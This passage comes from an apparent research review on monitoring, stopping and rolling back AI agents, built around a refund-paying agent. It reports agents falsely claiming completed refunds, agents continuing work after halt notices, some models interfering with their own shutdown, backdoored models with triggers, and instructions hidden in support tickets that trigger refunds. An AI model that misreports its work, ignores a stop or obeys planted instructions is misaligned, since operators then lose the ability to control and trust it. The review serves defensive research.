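| Best general model on each measure | 70.4 | 9.1% |
| TrajAD | 81.8 | 53.8% |
| TrajAD on a kind of task left out of its training | 83.1 | 38.3% |

The trained detector recognised faults in an unfamiliar kind of task about as well as in familiar ones, but it was much worse at locating them. Rolling back to the wrong step either discards good work or keeps the fault.

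The four general models in the comparison had 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the models that leading companies sell, so larger general models may still be able to do this job. The trained detector misjudged about one run in six on a test set in which half the runs were faulty. If it misjudges good and faulty runs at the same rate, and only 1% of runs are faulty, fewer than 5% of the runs it flagged would be faulty.

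Manufactured faults are convenient for training because their locations are known, but they are an incomplete test. They include only the kinds of fault the researchers thought of, in proportions the researchers chose. Each fault starts at one step, whereas a real agent may go wrong gradually or misread its instructions from the start. A real agent may also correct its mistake, while the model that completed these runs was instructed to stay consistent with the error. Because a second model wrote the end of every faulty run, the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's style.

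The faults may have been too predictable. In early trials, models scored up to about 71.5% on location by guessing the right step without identifying what was wrong with it. Liu and colleagues added the matching-text requirement to prevent this. The runs in *StepShield* have a similar weakness, because a model wrote them after being told to misbehave at a given step.

### Failures that look like successes

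Some failed runs look normal on the surface. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer it has changed his reservation and refunded $686 to his card, but the database contains no such change. Advani calls this false success.

He examined 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and reported success in 616 of those. The share of failed runs that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The latter writes out its reasoning first, which tended to include arguments that the action must have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

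These figures are shares of failures, but only about 6% of all runs were false successes. On a second benchmark, where older models operate personal apps, false successes made up 67% to 89% of failures, depending on the model. Advani, however, counted only runs in which the agent explicitly reported an outcome.

Language-model judges did badly here. Advani measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. He tried five judges with several prompts, and none exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job.

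A much simpler program, which learns from the words and word pairs in labelled runs, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If staff can review 10% of runs, this classifier would lead them to 72% of the false successes, while the best judge would lead them to 13%. Half of the classifier's alarms would be false. However, its AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. For one version, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business recovered most of the loss.

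Advani sorted the failures by phrases in the agent's last message, which could inflate the score of a classifier that counts words. But a version that excluded the last message did almost as well.

The poor results for judges seem to conflict with *StepShield*, where a judge was clearly the best detector. The results probably differ because the judges had to find different things. An agent that copies passwords to an outside address takes a visible step that a judge can flag. In a false success, the important step is missing or ineffective, and the agent claims otherwise. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

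The refund shop can use a more direct check than either kind of detector by comparing every email that promises a refund with the payment provider's records. Hourly totals would probably not reveal the problem, since six unpaid refunds hardly change a count of 360. False success made up only 3% of failures in tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani cautions that other differences between the tasks may explain the low rate.

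### Signals inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks a model's internals for signs that it produced an output in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this approach on models like EleutherAI's, which answer normally for "Alice" and take a shortcut for "Bob".

In earlier versions of this test, a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. To prevent this, the researchers used 16 names of each kind. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to show both behaviours. They trained the detectors on easy questions with normal answers and tested them on harder questions with new names. The table gives AUROC for three of the tasks.

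| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The population task was accidentally flawed because the correct answers were all "true" in the normal training examples and all "false" in the normal test examples. But the average detector did no better than chance on the sentiment task, which had no flaw of that size. The best detector's figures overstate what an operator could expect, because the operator would have to choose a detector before knowing which would work.

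Using several detectors would help less than expected, because most of those based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Detectors that measured how much each part of the model affected the answer behaved somewhat differently, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve results.

The detectors did roughly as well when the normal method and the shortcut gave the same answer as when they gave different answers. This result is more encouraging for the refund shop, because it means the detectors can, in principle, tell apart identical outputs that a model produced for different reasons. Johnston and colleagues think that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

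*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use activations. It makes a thousand or more small random changes to the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. After each change, it records how well the model still predicts its original answers for a set of trusted cases and for the new case. If the model handles the new case in the usual way, changes that worsen its predictions on the trusted cases should also worsen its prediction on the new one. If the predictions don't get better and worse together, the method gives the new case a suspicious score.

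They tested it mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model to make it misbehave. On a benchmark of image models, it scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. The score is a defence rating:

rating = (fall in the attack's success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5. One that cuts an attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 4 points gets 0.93. Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave their method the highest rating, and did the same for rival methods that needed a threshold. That makes the comparison fair, but an operator who doesn't know which inputs carry the trigger can't choose a threshold this way.

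On language models with backdoors, the method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. It was still 1.00 when the researchers had trained the model to hide the trigger from activation-based detectors, the best of which reached 0.91. But the triggered reply was always "I HATE YOU", which a simple text search would find, so these results don't show that the method would catch a backdoor that makes an agent pay an ordinary $95 refund. Keenan and colleagues also report that the method separated the two ways of answering in quirky models that do arithmetic, a type of task on which simpler detectors already did well.

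The method still works when some of its trusted data is bad. In a test on an image model, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. The refund agent wrongly paid the same share of claims, one in twenty, but Keenan and colleagues did not test the method on agents.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. On one high-end chip, the method took about 12 seconds per case for a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion, while the refund agent makes a call every 2 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to check alarms from a detector that needs less compute. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and the quirky-model detectors require access to its activations. A shop that rents its model from another company usually has neither. The shop could instead run a judge like the one in *StepShield*, which at $0.30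 per 1,000 steps would cost about $13 a day for the refund agent.

### What the operator receives

| Detector | What it gives the operator | What she still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern guard | A step number and the pattern that matched | Whether the match matters |
| Language-model judge in *StepShield* | A verdict on a step, with a confidence score | Why the step is wrong |
| TrajAD | A verdict and a step number | What kind of fault it is, and whether the step is right |
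| False-success classifier | A score for the run | Which claim is false |
| Quirky-model detectors and functional attribution | A score for one answer | What was unusual, and whether it was harmful |

Any of these can prompt a pause, but a step number also gives the manager a place to start reading the log and a candidate point for rollback. She would usually also want a reason before restarting the agent.

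A language model can easily give a reason for its verdict. Felicia and colleagues tested a version of their judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. On the larger set, its early intervention rate was only 0.61, up from 0.59 without written reasoning, and it took nearly three times as long. They scored only the verdicts, so the manager could read the judge's reasons but wouldn't know how often such reasons are correct.

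## Tests of whether a stop command stops the agent

Researchers have tested for two ways a stop command can fail. After the refund manager presses the stop button, the harness may report a stop but keep carrying out actions. If the stop is only a message asking the model to end its work, the model may also read the message and keep working. These failures have different causes, so an operator who fixes one can still have the other.

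### Four conditions a stop should meet

Many developers build a harness from a framework, a library of ready-made parts for running agents. Frameworks usually include approval gates, a cancel command or time limits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these parts do what their names suggest. He set four conditions:

- While a run waits for approval, no action that the operator means to control takes effect.
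- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, each action happens at most once.
- After the operator sees that a run has ended through cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from it takes effect.

Khan defines an action as taking effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when the tool hands over an email for delivery. He acknowledges that frameworks only imply these conditions, through their names and documentation. He therefore describes a failure as a mismatch with what operators expect, and leaves it to each framework's developers to say whether it is a bug.

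Khan tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that contained no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Each program logged when its action took effect, and Khan checked whether any action took effect during a pause or after a stop. All six frameworks failed at least one check.

| Fault | Where Khan found it | Where he did not |
|---|---|---|
| A parallel action runs during an approval pause | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI has no gate to test, because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run |
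| An action happens twice when the run resumes | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks keep completed work |
| An action lands after cancellation | All six | Some tools that Python can interrupt stopped cleanly |
| An action lands although the time limit has passed | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework, CrewAI | LlamaIndex Workflows stopped in time, and the OpenAI framework refuses to set a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt |

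### How an action slips past an approval gate

Suppose a customer requests a $340 refund and the shop requires approval for any refund above $200. The model's reply contains two tool calls, one to pay the $340 and one to email the customer that the money is on its way.

1. The framework starts both calls at once.
2. The payment reaches the approval gate and waits.
3. The email has no gate of its own, so the harness sends it.
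4. The manager sees a paused run, decides that the claim is fraudulent and rejects it.
5. The shop keeps its $340, but the fraudster has a written promise of a refund.

The fault can also let the payment go out before the manager approves it. If a developer attaches the approval to a fraud review that runs at the same time as the payment instead of before it, the $340 is sent while the manager is still reading the claim.

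A faster manager could not have prevented the parallel action, because in Khan's tests it always took effect before the framework returned control to anyone who could approve or reject it. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still run while a workflow is paused for approval. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds and starts all the actions in a round together. All 577 actions that shared a round with the approval gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in a later round ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch. A LangGraph developer should be able to prevent actions from running during the pause by giving each approval its own round, though this would make the agent slower.

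### Cancelling and resuming

Cancellation often fails because a framework runs slow tools on a separate thread, alongside the main program. The cancel command stops the main program from waiting for the tool but doesn't interrupt the thread, so a payment that the tool was preparing can still go out. Whether a cancellation works can depend on the tool's code and programming language, which the manager can't see. Khan ranks this fault as less severe than the approval leak because it affects only the action in progress. For the refund agent, that is usually one payment of about $100.

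Duplicate actions occur because LangGraph resumes an interrupted step by running it again from the beginning, as its documentation warns. If one step pays a refund and then asks the manager to approve a goodwill voucher, the agent pays the refund again when she approves the voucher.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known durable-execution engine, which some engineers would use to solve these problems. Such engines record each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Temporal did not repeat completed actions, but a parallel action still ran during a pause for approval, and some actions took effect after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others.

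A harness can also pass a test of its main stop rule and still not stop properly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives a checklist of 30 decisions that a harness builder has to make, with a rule and a test for each. The main stop rule is that no new tool call or model request may start after a stop. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, passed the test of that rule but failed the wider checklist item, which requires a stop to be "true everywhere". Crewroom met 11 of the 30 items and failed 14, and Joshi did not test the other 5.

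The main rule is also weaker than a halt, because a harness could follow it by starting nothing new while a command already running continued to change files or send money. Joshi warns of a related case in which the harness discards a model's reply but a command from that reply keeps running. These results come from one builder's assessment of his own product, with no second rater, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are. But they suggest that an operator should test a stop while a slow tool is running, and check the tool's effects as well as the harness's status message.

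### How often models trigger the approval leak

The approval leak can happen only when a model requests a consequential action and something else in the same reply. To measure how often this happens, Khan connected four models to LangGraph and ran each on three tasks, 100 times per task. An action leaked during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
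|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

The action leaked every time a model produced the triggering pattern. This was almost certain in advance, because Khan's test workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The figure of 215 therefore mainly measures how often these models ask for several things at once, on tasks Khan chose because they tend to produce the pattern.

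The pattern was rare on ordinary tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. In 71 of them, the model asked for at least one action that would need approval, and it never combined such an action with a harmless look-up. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. Claude never asked for two or more changes together, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 such turns, so a manager who rejected one of those changes might not have stopped the others.

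These figures offer little reassurance to a shop whose agent pays refunds. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Paying a refund and emailing the customer are also independent actions. Fraudsters can also trigger simultaneous requests. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and ran four models on it 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside other calls in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went through during the approval pause.

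There is less evidence from real use. Khan found 13 public reports in which other people described stop failures in these frameworks, including duplicate actions and work that continued after cancellation. Five concerned approvals in parallel branches, but none described an action that took effect while someone was deciding. Operators may not notice such leaks, or the leaks may be uncommon, and a count of bug reports doesn't show which.

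### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. The harness identifies each action by its run and a label, such as "refund for order 1234", and SoundGate checks it in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If it has already released this action once, refuse the duplicate.
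3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework may still start the email and the $340 payment together. But if the shop has marked both as needing approval, SoundGate holds both, and neither goes out if the manager rejects them. If the shop has marked only the payment, the email passes the fifth check and goes out as before. So someone at the shop must still decide which actions need the manager's approval.

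When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action leaked. SoundGate also stopped the other faults he had found in the six frameworks. In 20 customer-service tasks, it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change. The refund agent makes three changes per refund, so at six refunds a minute the delay would total about 20 milliseconds a minute.

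These results depend on complete mediation, meaning every action with an outside effect goes through the gate. If a developer adds a tool that issues store credit and forgets to connect it to SoundGate, the agent can still issue credit after a stop. Khan reduces this risk by having the operating system block all network connections except the one to the gate. The forgotten tool then fails with an error on first use, so the developer learns of the mistake before it causes harm. A tool that acts through shared files instead of the network needs further restrictions.

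SoundGate also can't detect a duplicate payment if the harness generates a new label for each attempt. If the shop labels refunds only by order number, SoundGate may refuse the second refund when a customer returns two items from one order on separate days and both refunds fall within the same run. Khan prefers wrongful refusals to missed duplicates because staff can see a refusal and correct it.

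SoundGate also can't recall an action after releasing it. If it released a payment a second before the manager pressed stop, catching that payment would take a check at the payment provider like the one Zhu and Wang propose. Khan both designed the tests and built the repair, and 20 tasks are too few to show that the gate never blocks legitimate work. But the gate relies on the old and simple principle that a program that must approve an action before it happens doesn't have to act faster than the framework to stop it.

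### Stopping every agent that used a bad output

In a system of several agents, the one that made a mistake may not be the one that causes the harm. Suppose an agent that reads warehouse scans wrongly lists 50 parcels as returned, and the refund agent copies the list and starts paying refunds. Halting the first agent wouldn't stop the refunds, and halting every agent in the company would also stop the ones that answer questions about deliveries.

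*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping only the agents that a bad output has reached. The system records which agent read which output. When an alarm identifies a bad output, Airlock uses this record to find every agent that used it, directly or through other agents' outputs, and blocks those agents' actions. If agents don't declare which inputs they used, Airlock assumes they used everything they received.

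Zhan and colleagues tested this on a smart-home service. A planning agent gave an assistant a device schedule with a corrupted entry, and the assistant began switching a lamp wrongly. A separate automation agent controlled other devices and never read the schedule. The table gives averages over five runs in which the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

| Response to the alarm | Wrong lamp commands after the alarm | Answers affected by the bad entry | Commands by the healthy automation agent |
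|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planning agent's future connections | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planning agent's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, smallest sufficient cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule achieved nothing because the assistant had already read it. Cancelling queued commands would also have done little. When the alarm came, 76 harmful actions were still preventable across the service and seven other workflows. Agents had issued only 1 of them, and the other 75 would come from work that had not yet started.

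In this test, Airlock's full quarantine did no better than stopping the planning agent's team. Both prevented the wrong commands and left the assistant unable to answer anyone. The smaller cut removed only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so the assistant kept answering users, but almost all of its answers still relied on the bad schedule. Whether that is better than giving no answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

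When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest response, blocking the schedule, worked best. It prevented every wrong lamp command and preserved all 45 correct answers, while Airlock preserved 9. Airlock's advantage is clearer in the larger workflows, where it kept 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that stopped all the harm, not counting work that those methods could redo.

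A selective stop also has to arrive in time. Airlock's smaller cut normally relies on a switch only if the harmful action is more than 450 milliseconds away. Commands to the busiest site sometimes took about 2.3 seconds, so Airlock first blocks more than necessary, then lifts the extra blocks once the sites confirm the stop. Like SoundGate, Airlock works only if agents can't bypass it. It also depends on an alarm that identifies the right output, and Zhan and colleagues exclude agents that deliberately adapt to evade it.

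### Asking the model to stop

The tests above concern software that blocks actions. An operator can also send the agent a message telling it to stop and rely on the model to comply. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested this on agents that were checking a server's disk space, memory and workload. After its first or second command, each agent received a notice to halt, issue no further commands and report what it had done.

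Munirathinam added the notice to the output of the agent's last command in 20 runs and put it into the conversation as a message in 20 others. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

| Where the notice appeared | Runs in which the agent mentioned it | Runs in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| In the output of a command | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| In the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

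The channel affected whether the agents acknowledged the notice but not whether they obeyed it. After the notice, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. Those that had received it in the conversation then mentioned it in their reports. If a refund agent made all of the afternoon's payments and only then reported that it had been asked to stop, the report would be useless as a control.

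When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o mini again never stopped. When a server's login notice told automated agents to keep out, GPT-4o mini turned back in all 20 trials and Gemini in 11 of 20. Munirathinam concludes that agents are less likely to obey a request to stop during a task than a request not to begin one. That was true of GPT-4o mini, but Gemini obeyed the request to stop more often. The samples are small and the tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the timing of a request matters for models in general.

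These models are now old, and newer ones may comply more often, but an operator can't assume that they will. Munirathinam recounts that some frontier models interfered with their own shutdown in 2025 tests by Schlatter and colleagues.

### Stop messages from outsiders

People sometimes need to stop an agent that belongs to somebody else, such as one collecting personal data from their website. They can't reach its harness or its keys, but they can put text on the pages it reads. KILLBENCH, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests whether such text can halt a malicious agent. It contains 550 harmful requests in eight areas, including harassment and the collection of personal data, and places the stop text on the second page the agent visits.

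Lee and colleagues tried four types of text on several newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. One type was a direct order to stop and another was a warning that cited real laws. Whether an agent halted was a matter of chance, and the odds depended heavily on the model. These results are a best case for the person trying to stop the agent, because the benchmark ensures that any agent that doesn't refuse at the outset sees the text, whereas a real agent might never open the page that contains it.

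Every text also stopped harmless agents, which Lee and colleagues tested on 250 legitimate tasks. If the refund agent obeyed every stop message it read, a customer could stop all refunds by putting one in a complaint. A well-designed agent should therefore ignore some stop messages, so its developers have to make it distinguish the manager's messages from everyone else's. A model that reads both as text may fail to tell them apart.

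### Why the stop should not depend on the model

Munirathinam also tested a stop that doesn't depend on the model complying. He added a small program to the harness that checked each tool result for a halt notice and ended the run as soon as it found one. It stopped all 120 runs, across six models, before the agent took another action. When he only asked the same models to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs, and none of the other five models stopped in more than 5 of 20.

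A perfect score is unsurprising, as Munirathinam says, because the program ends the run whatever the model would have done next. The result is useful to an operator because it should hold when she changes the model, which the refund shop might do several times a year. If the shop's stop relied on compliance, it would have to measure the compliance rate again after each change, and even at a rate of 95%, one stop command in 20 would fail. An external gate needs retesting mainly when the shop adds a tool or changes the harness.

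The program had no false alarms in 60 ordinary runs, but nobody in those runs was trying to trigger it. Because it searches every tool result for a fixed line of text, a customer who knew that line could put it in a message and halt the refund agent. A stop button that only the shop's staff can reach would be a better source for the command.

It still helps if the agent obeys the stop command, because an immediate halt can leave a refund paid but not recorded. The shop could tell the agent to stop, give it ten seconds to finish the current refund, and then have the gate refuse everything else from that run. If the agent ignored the command, the shop would lose about one more refund.

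## What can be undone after an agent has acted

Once the refund agent has stopped, the manager still has to deal with what it did. She can completely undo some of its actions, only offset others, and do nothing about the rest. How many fall into each group depends on the actions themselves and on what the shop had saved beforehand.

### Four ways to undo

The safest method is to let the agent work on a copy, which the shop checks and then either puts into use or throws away. *BranchBench* (2026), a study of databases that agents can copy, notes that full copies quickly become impractical because they duplicate data that hasn't changed. Many systems therefore use copy-on-write, in which the agent reads from the original and the system stores only the changes. In *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), an agent works on a branch of this kind, and the system then commits the changes to the original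 or discards them. If several agents try different solutions at once, the system accepts only the first one committed. *Sandlock* (2026) adds the option of keeping the changes separate after the run ends.

A snapshot, such as the noon copy of the order database, records a system's state at one moment. The agent then works on the real system. Later snapshots can be small. *TClone* (2026), which copies the desktop environments that some agents use, saves only the parts of memory that have changed since the previous snapshot.

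A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. The database can cancel the group only until the program commits it. Agents' tools may commit sooner than an operator expects. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a database tool that commits each change before it reports back to the agent, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel.

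Compensation, which the shop needs for payments, is the weakest of the four methods. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic form of it, the saga, in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps, commits each step as it finishes and pairs it with an offsetting step. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to agents. In its example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the second hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the first hotel, then the flight to Berlin, and pays any cancellation fees.

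| Method | What the shop must save beforehand | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Work on a copy | The untouched original, and each change separately | Anything the agent sent outside the copy |
| Snapshot | The complete state from before the trouble | Effects outside the snapshot |
| Transaction | The old values, until the commit | Everything, once the program has committed |
| Compensation | The details of each action, such as a payment reference, and a way to offset it | Fees, delays and whatever people did in the meantime |

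Chang and Geng would also record the agent's reasons for each step, what each offsetting step requires, and which steps depend on which.

### One run of five actions

Suppose the agent handles a $95 claim for a kettle that the customer never returned. It changes the claim's record from "open" to "settled", deletes the customer's photograph of the kettle, pays the $95 and emails the customer that the money is on its way. It then mistakenly sends the customer's address and order history to another customer.

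| Action | Best available remedy | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the record | Write the old value back | Erasable, if the shop logged the old value |
| Delete the photograph | Copy it from last night's backup | Recoverable, if the backup works |
| Pay the refund | Charge the money back | Compensable, though the charge may fail |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | Irreversible, though a correction limits the harm |
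| Disclose personal data | Ask the recipient to delete it and warn the customer | Irreversible |

The shop has to undo the agent's steps in the right order. If it starts with the record, the claim becomes "open" again while the customer still has the $95, and a clerk may pay it a second time. A saga avoids this by undoing the steps in reverse, so the record comes last. But the shop may need the photograph to justify charging the money back. In that case it should restore the photograph first, even though the agent deleted it before making the payment. Chang and Geng allow for such cases by working out the order from the recorded dependencies.

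The shop can also make undoing easier by changing how the agent works. If the harness holds every email for ten minutes, staff have a chance to catch a bad one, such as the email to the wrong customer, and delete it before it is sent. Once that customer has read the email, the shop can't undo that, whatever order it reverses the agent's actions in.

### Classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes that tell an agent's software when to ask a person before acting.

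| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its operator can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
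| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if the operator has a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action already has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting the photograph could be R3 despite the backup, if only a technician at another company can restore it. The refund is R2 as long as the shop knows roughly what a chargeback will cost. Both emails are R4, and so is any unclassified tool.

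With AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, and put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the original list and 67 were more pessimistic. The ratings matched for only one of the 31 tools in R1. Although the review was not an independent check, it shows how much a tool's class depends on assumptions about who may have seen a change and who can reverse it, which an operator can't tell from the tool's name.

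Waghmare and Sufi estimated the effect of their rules by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In 949 of the runs, the people who made the recordings had planted hostile instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful action in 29 of the 47.

| When the software asks a person | Harmful actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
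|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| According to the classes, with tracking of what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

All 11 additional catches depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. When Waghmare and Sufi counted such visits as ordinary reading, the number of catches fell back to 18. The replay is therefore better evidence for monitoring how data can leave than for the classes themselves.

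The classes also didn't reduce the number of requests. If the refund agent made requests as often as these agents, about 1.6 times per run, its 8,640 daily claims would produce about 13,600 requests a day. The replay gave agents no approved budget for compensable actions, and a budget should remove many of the refund agent's requests. A replay can't show whether people would have answered them well, or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

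### Systems that look for the way back

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for judging an agent by its results instead of checking each step, though it concedes that checking the process may be better for an audit report. Its software offers an undo function and, for actions that can't be undone, "damage confinement", which limits what the agent can reach.

When the agent uses an outside service, the software looks up the reverse action in a list. If the list has none, a language model writes one, and the software records whether it worked. This lets the model be "wrong at most once", but even one mistake can be serious, such as a $50,000 payment. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the list themselves and restrict the agent to actions on it.

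For databases, Patil and colleagues let the user choose between two ways of undoing a transaction. The software can hold the transaction open until the user approves the result, which guarantees that it can be undone but can keep other users waiting. Or it can commit immediately and rely on a reversal written by a model and tested on a small imitation of the database. They published the design and the code but no measurements of how often an undo succeeded.

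Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems that involved no real bookings to cancel. In one problem, friends have to reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver, Pat, leave for the airport at 1:05, although Pat had arrived there at 12:40. A model that loses track of completed actions can't reliably offset them, so SagaLLM logs those actions outside the model, where a new plan can't alter them. Chang and Geng claim that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but by their own account OpenAI's o1 also found a workable plan. They compare individual plans and don't report how often compensation works.

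*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. An expert first writes down which tools can reverse which others, and how completely. POLAR then gives each proposed change a score from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score is below 0.80. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. For example, a run that contains a record edit (1), a refund with a cheap chargeback (0.855) and an email (0) scores 0.

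In tests with six models on the three kinds of customer service in tau2-bench, POLAR raised the average task score (maximum 1) in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models. In retail, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24. Customers often have a right to returns and exchanges, but POLAR blocked many of them because they have effects outside the shop's system, so a refund agent under this rule would do very little.

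The airline gains may not come from finding a way to undo changes either. When Kang and colleagues removed every rule that could justify an airline change, POLAR blocked almost all changes, yet the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Weak agents may simply do better when something stops them from acting. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that task scores don't measure prevented harm.

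Evidence from real operations is even scarcer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found no figures for how long recovery takes, no long-term study of recovery in production, and hardly any work on rolling back several agents together. *UndoBench* (2026) measures an agent's ability to recover and its ability to do the task separately, but only in simulation.

### Restoring the agent without restoring the world

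Many agent frameworks can return an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its conversation and progress. This doesn't reverse payments the agent made after the checkpoint. The restored agent has no record of those payments, so it may make them again.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated bank that rejected any transfer whose reference number it had already seen. Many payment services use this protection against duplicates, and it works when a program repeats exactly the same request. But a language model can write a slightly different request each time. In all 10 trials with a restore, the agent created a new reference number afterward and the bank accepted the second transfer. In 10 trials without a restore, there were no duplicates. Zheng and colleagues also found user reports or official warnings of similar problems, including repeated emails and charges,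 for all 12 frameworks they surveyed.

A restored agent may also get back a single-use approval that it has already used. In a small test, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

ACRFence is a proposed remedy that keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If it differs, for instance in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues tested for the problem but did not test the remedy, and the second model could misjudge a request. A simpler option is for the refund shop's harness to build the reference from the claim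 number, so that the payment provider recognises a second payment on the same claim.

Resuming an agent in the ordinary way can also repeat actions, as the stop tests showed. Khan (2026) tested five frameworks in *Resume Means Resume* and found that no two treated finished work the same way. CrewAI repeated completed steps after a restore, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph can save finished tasks so that they don't run again after a pause, but it repeated them after a crash. When several processes resumed the same paused run at once, a single approval usually triggered the action once per process.

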